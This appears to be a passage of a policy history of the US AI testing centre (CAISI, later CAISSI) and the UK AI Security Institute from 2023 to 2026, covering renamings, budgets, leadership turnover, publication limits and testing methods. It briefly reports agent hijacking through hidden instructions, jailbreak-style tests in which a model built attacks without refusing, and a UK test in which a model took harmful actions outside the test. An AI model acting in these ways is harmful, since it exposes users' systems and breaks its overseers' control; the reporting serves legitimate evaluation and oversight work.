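The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect federal networks, power companies, hospitals and local governments from attack, and now has a role in testing AI models. Unlike 18F and the Digital Service, it has its own statute, which Congress passed in 2018. The statute has kept the agency open, but *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, have resigned or lost their jobs since January 2025.

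The administration said it was returning CISA to its core work of defending networks. Republicans had accused the agency of censorship because of its earlier work on election misinformation. That could justify closing the small misinformation team, but it can't account for a loss of 1,000 people.

When David Stern left CISA, the agency lost the main person behind a scheme that warns organisations when criminals have entered their networks but have not yet locked their files. The warnings rely on tips from outside security researchers, who have to know whom to call and trust that person to act quickly. Any successor will have to earn that trust again.

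CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said early in 2026 that he planned to hire about 300 people to fill gaps. The president's budget for 2027 proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions and cutting over $700 million. If Congress accepted it, CISA would be recruiting while it shrank, which might make specialists with other offers hesitate to apply.

In August, House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected the agency and how it had replaced the knowledge it lost. State and local officials had already complained of slower responses and less support. GAO confirmed that it had received the request and was deciding whether and when to do the work.

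A month later, three of the Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to report whether it still had the people, training and certifications for each major task, such as hunting for intruders, responding to incidents, supporting states and dealing with risks from AI. The military uses similar reviews to check whether a force can carry out its missions (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

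This would be far more informative than a headcount. It would have revealed NIFA's missing budget office in 2019 and, later, the loss of experience that remained after its staff numbers recovered. The obvious weakness is that CISA would be assessing itself, and its leaders may not want to tell Congress which jobs nobody can do, or risk revealing this to foreign hackers. The bill had no Republican sponsor when it was introduced, although members of both parties have voiced concern about the scale of the cuts.

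### Hiring technologists again

The administration soon began looking for new technologists. In August 2025 Trump created a National Design Studio to improve government websites and appointed Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, to lead it. 18F and the Digital Service had done much of the same work.

In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 engineers and other specialists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. The advertised salaries were roughly $150,000 to $200,000, so filling every position would cost $150 million to $200 million a year in salaries alone. Within days, Kupor said that some 25,000 people had expressed interest. Starks reports that the White House has also been planning a cybersecurity academy to address shortages in that field.

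The government can evidently still attract applicants, and younger recruits may know newer tools better than the people who left. But they will have fewer experienced colleagues to explain how a benefits system works or why an earlier attempt to replace it failed. OPM wanted the first Tech Force recruits in place by the end of March 2026. Anyone who started then will finish in spring 2028, about when they will know enough to train others.

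## 2023 to 2026: The US AI evaluation centre under three names

The office that tests advanced AI models for the US government has kept more of its expertise than one might expect after two renamings. After the first, in 2025, its testers kept using the same kinds of tests and gained access to more companies' models. Its serious losses came in 2026, when two directors left within about three months and the administration restricted what it could publish. Nearly all of this happened before the office got its third name in September.

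### An institute without a statute

The AI Safety Institute grew out of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order begins by listing possible harms from AI: fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. In November the Commerce Department created the institute inside NIST. Congress passed no law to establish it, so a later commerce secretary could redirect or close it without anyone's approval.

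At first the institute had few staff, no tests of its own and no right to examine any company's models. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it would work on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements that let the institute test their models before release.

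In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. A specialist in language models may not know whether an answer about nuclear material is dangerous. Energy Department scientists do, but they often can't explain it to anyone without a security clearance. The taskforce gave the institute, a small office, a way to use their expertise.

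### The feared layoffs of 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute carried on. Kelly announced her departure in early February. Two weeks later, news reports said that NIST was about to dismiss as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff, starting with people on probation. In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) pointed out that this could end the institute, because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

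Kelly wrote as she left that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. As its outgoing director she had reason to praise it, but the institute's critics don't seem to have disputed her claim. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing three weeks before the reports.

The institute survived and went on testing. It is unclear how many people it lost that spring, because there seems to be no public series of staff counts for the office under any of its names. GAO compared total staff with experienced staff at the relocated farm research agencies, but outsiders can't do the same here without those counts.

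### The second name and the new mandate

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. NIST (2025) confirmed in a presentation that the centre would stay within the agency.

The table's left column comes from Kelly's statements and the institute's announcements in 2024. The right column comes from the task list that Lutnick's department issued with the new name.

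| Subject | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | Finding and reducing the risks of AI models | Industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | National security and public safety | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| AI-made content | Watermarking | Not listed |
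| Developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Foreign models | Not a stated priority | Testing rivals' models for capabilities and hidden backdoors, and tracking who adopts them |
| Other agencies | Leading the TRAINS taskforce | Coordinating tests with the military, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Other countries | Working with allies on a level playing field for companies | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

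The new list dropped much of what had made the institute controversial. It also omitted the risks to consumers and the labour market that ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* mentions. But most of the office's technical work had concerned dangerous capabilities, and that work stayed, so a tester who was checking in May whether a model could help someone attack a network could do the same in July.

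The harder question was whose interests the centre served. An office that is industry's main contact in the government and lobbies foreign governments on industry's behalf may hesitate to publish a damaging result about an American company. Nothing on the list creates the same conflict over Chinese companies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change. Its president, Brad Carson, had called the reported layoffs "a gift to China" in February. In June he said the new focus on security and model evaluation was sound and that lawmakers now had to make sure the centre had enough resources and authority, but a year later it was short of both.

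The list hardly changed when the centre took its third name in 2026. On the centre's page, NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. SSTI, a non-profit that follows research policy, reprinted the 2025 wording, under which the centre was to work on voluntary standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In the current wording, the centre is to work with "NIST staff".

### What carried on

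Under its second name, CAISI, the centre published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Later that year it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that the model was only a modest improvement on the DeepSeek model it had tested before. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It used nine sets of tests across five subjects and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

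Such comparisons need the earlier results and people who remember how the team ran the tests. Several scores from the May report reappear, to more decimal places, in the centre's next evaluation, so the team had evidently kept its files in order through a change of name, administration and leadership.

The centre also found problems that a company had missed. OpenAI said its work with NIST had turned up two new vulnerabilities in its AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Its engineers first thought other safeguards made the flaws useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and this could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. Outside testers are most useful when, as here, the people who built the safeguards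 trust them too much.

The centre has carried out more evaluations than it has published. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from The Standing, an anonymous site that tracks government conduct, puts the total at more than forty. The site describes all of them as public, which seems wrong because the centre has published only a handful of full reports on individual models. The rest were presumably private tests for developers and other agencies.

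The centre's access also grew. By May 2026 the TRAINS taskforce had members from more than ten agencies. That month the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing of their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the centre's new directives. The addition of xAI was notable because Elon Musk's company had not joined the other large developers who signed up to help the original institute with its guidelines.

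In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft says it signed because it wanted government expertise on national security risks and because good evaluation depends on long collaboration rather than one-off tests. Companies could reasonably want that expertise for their own benefit, since a government tester may know about threats that they have no way to learn about.

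In the same month, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the new agreements, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The agreements seem to have stayed in force.

### How the centre tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The centre finished testing it on 8 July. Its 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), shows much of what the office knows how to do.

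The team downloaded the model and ran it on rented servers instead of sending questions to Z.ai in China. It used the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to its customers. To check its setup, the team first repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching scores. It also found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Without these checks, the team could easily have mistaken its own errors for weaknesses in the model.

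It then ran nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real faults in public software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
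| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 comes within 6 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, but trails it by 36 on another, PortBench. SWE-Bench is public, so its problems and solutions may have ended up in a model's training data, while the centre wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private. PortBench is also a different kind of task, so leaked answers may not explain the whole gap. Still, Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A buyer could not have learned from Z.ai that the model performed significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on the centre's private test.

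To compare models that took different tests, the centre uses item response theory, a method from the scoring of school exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task at the same time. In its simplest form, on the centre's scale, the relationship is

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, or odds of 1 to 1. A model with 400 more points has about a 91 percent chance, or odds of 10 to 1. The calculation also uses older benchmarks from the centre's earlier reports, so losing those results would damage the comparison with past models. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at cyberattacks as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That put it roughly six months behind overall and four months behind in cyberattacks.

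The last part of the evaluation examined safeguards, and the results depended on how the team asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the team used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused when the team simply gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The biology test measures only whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct, so it is weak evidence of how much they would help an attacker.

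The report depended on American companies' cooperation too. For the capability tests, the centre used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with some of the public versions' safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities. Without its arrangements with developers, the centre could still have tested GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, but it could not have compared it fairly with the American models.

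### Two directors in one spring and summer

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Axios and Transformer report that he lasted four days, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. A department official gave a milder account, telling the Daily Signal that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing his paperwork (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

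Burns would have had to judge the models of a company he had just left, which was a reasonable objection to his appointment. But few people understand these models well without having worked for a developer, and the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. If recent employment at the wrong company can end an appointment in four days, other specialists may not apply.

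The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes a Commerce official who said Fall's appointment was always temporary and a new director would follow in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. In November ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had lost other staff.

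Two people familiar with the centre said that testing continued as before, and Transformer described the testers in July as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But officials could make decisions without them. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, only days before the administration imposed export controls on both, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the tested model could do. The decision, however, came out of a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders. Neither the officials nor the companies had any legal duty to take account of the centre's findings.

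The centre was also short of money. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and says that the British institute had more than three times the staff. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. The request suggests that OpenAI found the tests useful, though it may also reflect a preference for one competent federal tester over many state regulators.

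### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave some AI evaluation work to other agencies. It told the treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Those agencies also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

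The centre could still test models, but its mandate covers unclassified evaluations, and another body would now hold the most sensitive cyber results. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

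The security argument for the pause is good in some cases. Attackers who read that a model can break into a certain kind of network know which model to try. If the model is unreleased, secrecy may give defenders time to fix the flaws it can exploit. Companies may also reveal more to a tester who will not publish what they share. The NSA can compare what a model can do with real attacks that the agency can't discuss in public.

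Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted much of this but objected in a letter to the White House dated 26 June. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and asked the administration to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the centre had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. If such reports were classified, a hospital choosing a model could not use them.

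Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to neglect a result. Outsiders could not remind British officials of the Building Research Establishment's unpublished cladding test of 2001 because they had never heard of it. A classified AI result could be neglected in the same way if the few people cleared to read it are busy or would rather not act on it.

### What the centre still publishes

The halt was less complete than reported. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 results on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

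In that evaluation, Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no defenders and its designers had deliberately included a way in, so real companies' networks would be harder to break into. The report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4 percent in the centre's own report. A difference in setup probably explains the discrepancy, but confirming this would require both sets of files.

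On its news page on NIST's website, the centre later posted an item about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. But in November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then, members of Congress had been asking for three months why it no longer published reports on certain systems.

Both accounts are partly right. The model reports since June have all been about Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. The earlier reports under the centre's second name seem to have followed the same pattern, so it is hard to identify a report on an American model that disappeared. The larger loss may be regular assessments of American models that the centre never published. By May 2026 it had agreements with five leading American developers and could have begun publishing such assessments, as it did for Z.ai's models.

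This pattern fits the security argument, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so keeping its abilities secret would protect little. It fits equally well with a wish to publicise Chinese companies' failings but not those of American companies. A policy setting out what the centre may publish, and who decides, would help outsiders distinguish between these explanations, but the administration does not seem to have issued one.

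The centre also continued to publish technical guidance. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do something they were not told to do during training or testing. The practices cover monitoring agents, preserving evidence, shutting the activity down and notifying the government. On 24 November the centre released its draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which was still the newest item on NIST's AI news page on 5 December.

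Such guidance is evidence that the staff still have their skills and can share their methods, but it does not describe how a particular model behaved.

### "Super intelligence"

The centre got its third name after Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's AI security centre became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The order exempts statutory documents, so existing laws still refer to artificial intelligence.

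The order affected NIST's records immediately. NIST has had a web page about its AI work since June 2017, and changed it on 30 September, the day after the order. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* but still carries its 2017 publication date, so a future researcher could conclude that NIST was studying superintelligence in 2017. NIST's news list still has older items about "artificial intelligence", so nobody can find the whole record with one search term.

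The terms have also become less precise. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The incident guidance defines an "SI agent" as a system that can interact with an environment and pursue a goal on its own, which describes many ordinary AI products. Specialists will understand this easily, but a member of Congress might well think the centre tests machines smarter than people.

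### Closer to the White House

In October Reuters, citing The Information, said three senior officials from the centre would begin reporting to two White House officials: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

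A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The export-control episode supports this, because the centre had tested one of the models but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. An official who works for Kratsios can at least attend the meetings where such decisions are made. Some people told the Associated Press that the move might also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it clearly needs.

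Critics worry that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. They have some reason to worry, because the administration has mostly relied on companies to police themselves. In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. A tester who reports to the officials who negotiated the pact might be reluctant to announce that a company has broken it.

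The history of presidential science advice supports both sides. Eisenhower's scientists had influence because they were close to the president, and this closeness also let Nixon dismiss their successors. Kratsios's own office is now established by statute, but the statute does not protect a NIST office that reports to him informally.

Either change would be easier to defend without the other. If the centre still published its results freely, outsiders could see whether the White House was altering its conclusions. Its managers would have less political reason to slant the results, even secret ones, if the centre reported only to NIST. With both changes in place, the public has to trust the same few officials to hear bad news and act on it.

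### Separating the name from the other causes

The third name cannot have caused most of the damage, because it came at the end of September. Burns and Fall had both left by the end of July, and the halt to publication began in June. The renaming itself confused records, made the vocabulary vaguer and took some staff time. NIST could repair most of this with redirects and a good index.

The first renaming is harder to judge because Lutnick changed the centre's mandate at the same time. The new mandate ended the work on watermarks, which would have stopped even under the old name and might have continued under the new one if the mandate had stayed the same. The new name may even have helped to protect the rest of the centre's work, since an office called the AI Safety Institute was an obvious target for an administration that disliked talk of AI safety. The testing staff, the agreements and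 the taskforce all survived the renaming, though nobody can prove that the new name helped.

The most important losses now come from changes in leadership and control. Replacing the director twice left the centre without a permanent head to argue for its budget or defend its right to publish. Administration officials decided to stop most publication without needing a vote in Congress, and the centre had also been created without one. The planned move of three experienced senior officials would also deprive a very small office of their time, whatever its effect on their influence.

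Funding is a slower problem. On $10 million or $15 million a year, the centre can test a few models well, as it did with GLM-5.2, but each of five American developers may release several important models a year, and Chinese developers add more. When the team can't test everything, its managers have to choose which models to test, and outsiders who see only the Chinese results can't know which ones the managers left out.

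## 2023 to 2026: The UK AI Security Institute and other national institutes

The American centre's British counterpart had four names in 22 months but kept most of its work throughout. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has since lost its parent department, and it also lost early access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

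The 2023 taskforce was supposed to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. When it became an institute, DSIT kept the adoption work, and the institute concentrated on testing and safety research. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June 2023 and still held the post when Kyle announced the fourth name.

### What changed in February 2025

Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change." The testing stayed nearly the same, but the mandate changed more. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the original aim was to explore all the risks of AI.

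| | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Range of risks | Everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI | Serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks |
| Bias | Included | Excluded, along with freedom of speech |
| Crime | No separate team | A new team with the Home Office, working on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse |
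| Dangers from the models themselves | Included | Included |
| Developers' cooperation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias, citing a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI and a programme on responsible adoption. This was a weak guarantee, since the government abolished DSIT 17 months later. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised the lack of a single body to coordinate AI regulation and warned that people harmed by AI could fall through gaps in regulation. The institute might not have closed those gaps. It had no power over the employers and public authorities that use AI, and people who test whether models can help with weapons may not be the right people to judge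 a hiring tool.

Some research on society continued after the change. After the renaming, the journal *Science* published the institute's large study of how chatbots persuade people.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw a turn towards defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* pointed to the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Later appointments fit this reading. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. But Kyle had also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and he warned in his letter that the models themselves could be dangerous, as well as people's misuse of them. The American centre's new mandate, issued four months later, by contrast focused especially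 on foreign rivals.

### A new parent in 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The staff stayed in the Civil Service, so their employer did not change.

The institute was luckier than many other parts of government. Nearly two months later, ministers admitted that some policy areas still had no department and some staff did not know where they would work (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). A consultant quoted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) no longer expected to get any work done before September or October.

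The institute also showed signs of strain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked in July to meet its staff and got no confirmation until September. They then offered a date when MPs were away. In his letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told the director, Henry de Zoete, that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The reorganisation may have caused the delay, though Byrne doesn't mention it. The institute gave evidence to the committee on 13 October.

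At the end of September the institute also lost its full-time chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had helped to build its research programme and advised the prime minister on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances. Leung stayed on as vice-chair and an adviser to the government's new AI taskforce, so the institute can still ask her about the reasons for earlier decisions, but she no longer runs its technical work day to day.

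The move probably gave the institute more influence. Ball points out that the Government Digital Service, which modernised public services online, relied on the Cabinet Office's authority to get reluctant departments to comply. The institute now has that authority behind it, but its move raises the same worry about independence as the American centre's move closer to the White House.

### Six times the money, or eight?

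Two published comparisons of the British and American budgets seem to disagree, mainly because they use different American figures. An exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, allows a rough conversion.

| Comparison | American budget | British budget as a multiple | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, November 2026 | $10 million | About 8 | $80 million, or £60 million |
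| Transformer, July 2026 | $15 million | Almost 6 | Just under $90 million, or £67 million |

The American figures differ only because Transformer counts the technology loan. Both comparisons are consistent with a British budget of £60 million to £67 million a year.

The funding gap between the UK institute and the American centre is likely to widen. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover. Spread evenly over three years, it would be £40 million a year, or about $54 million, more than five times the American centre's regular budget.

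Official staff counts are hard to find for both the British institute and its American counterpart. If Transformer's staffing ratio of more than three to one is right, the British institute has up to about twice as much money per employee. Some of that money presumably pays for computing and research grants to outsiders.

The institute has recruited well despite offering lower pay than private companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. High pay is therefore unlikely to explain its success in recruiting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

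### How Inspect works

Much of what the institute knows about running tests is free to download. In May 2024 it released Inspect, the testing software its teams use, as open source, so anyone may copy and change it.

A test in Inspect, called a task, combines a set of problems with a solver, the procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a scorer, which marks the results. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can break into badly protected computers. For each computer, the problem set contains instructions and a hidden password that the model has to find. The solver gives the model a command line on a sealed-off machine, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and stops after, say, 100 steps. The scorer then checks the model's answer against the password. For essay-style answers, which have no single correct wording, a scorer can have a second model grade them against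 written criteria.

Keeping these parts separate makes a test easier to hand over. A new team can run the old problems on a new model, or keep the same model and try a better solver to see whether the old one was limiting the model's performance. Inspect also logs every message and command, so later testers can check for cheating.

But the team still has to decide what counts as enough evidence. If a model succeeds in a share p of n independent attempts, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result, is roughly

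√(p(1 − p) / n)

In the joint British and American evaluation of July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. That is a success rate of 10 percent, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10), or about 9.5 percentage points. Ten attempts can't reliably distinguish a model that almost always fails from one that succeeds a quarter of the time. More attempts would narrow the range, but each is long and expensive, and the money might be better spent on a different test. Inspect can calculate the standard error, but someone with experience has to decide whether to run more attempts or a different test.

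Inspect also doesn't include the institute's most valuable test problems. The institute keeps some test sets private, as the American centre does with PortBench. Classified knowledge about weapons and real cyberattacks can't be included in a public download either. A government with only Inspect could run a biology test competently but not know which answers would help an attacker.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If Britain closed its institute, these organisations would still have their own copies and a reason to maintain them, much as volunteers put 18F's guides back online. But Inspect needs more upkeep than a guide does, because developers keep changing how their models connect to other software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry's standard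 tool, but only with sustained government support.

### What the institute still publishes

In October 2026 the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about one of its own tests that went wrong in July, when a model took harmful actions outside the test. Its researchers replayed the scenario to find out why. The subject was awkward for both the institute and the American company that made the model. By contrast, the American centre's model reports since June have all focused on Chinese models.

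The AI Security Institute also publishes comparisons between countries' models. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American centre separately put GLM-5.2 four months behind, which is consistent with the UK finding, but the two institutes work closely together and could share a mistake.

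Developers' safety documents give some evidence of the quality of the British institute's tests. Transformer looked at those that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre, though the centre may have reported some privately.

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Burnham a four-page letter, and his office published it the next day. The letter is evidence that the institute had direct access to the head of government, which few technical bodies have. It is weaker evidence that the institute was free to publish, since Burnham's office controlled the release.

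### Other institutes and the renamed network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, many set up with British help. Some started under another name. Singapore's began in 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and the government designated it the country's AI Safety Institute in May 2024. It already had a host and researchers, so it could join international work within months.

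In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In a trial of joint testing, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1. Within eight months, the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. The network dropped it too in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

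The joint work continued after these changes. The network completed an exercise on testing AI agents in 2025, and the British and American institutes evaluated Kimi K3 together in July 2026. By then both institutes had changed their names, and the British one had just lost its parent department. This is good evidence that shared methods can survive one partner's reorganisation, although it covers less than two years and neither institute had closed. If the American centre had closed, the British team could have kept using the methods, but it would have lost a partner with its own contacts in American companies and security agencies.

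### Seventeen days without new models

The British institute has always depended on developers' goodwill to see models before release. In 2024, MPs were worried by reports that some companies had not provided the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly. Access then improved, and a minister told MPs that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

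In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. In the meantime the institute kept its staff, software and files, and it could still test any model that the public could use or download. But it could not warn a company about a flaw in a new model before release, when a warning is most useful.

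The White House understandably wanted the first look at models that might affect American security. The effect on Britain was still serious, because a foreign government had interrupted the institute's most important work without changing British law or spending any money. Although seventeen days is a short time for a department, a developer can finish testing a model and release it in less.

### A body without a statute

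As of early December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute has no statute of its own. It is part of the Cabinet Office, so ministers can merge it, change its mandate or close it without an Act of Parliament. It is not a regulator and cannot require a company to provide a model.

In the months before the 2025 renaming, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that a planned bill would have made the institute an arm's-length body, further from ministers, and turned companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. By July 2025 the government was less committed to the idea. When an MP asked whether it would give the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark,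 then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The move to the Cabinet Office a year later put the institute closer to ministers instead.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator that could punish companies for violating people's rights. Parliament could create the regulator without changing the institute's position, leaving the institute's testers in the Cabinet Office without a statutory basis or a legal right to examine companies' models. The regulator might also compete with the institute for the same few specialists.

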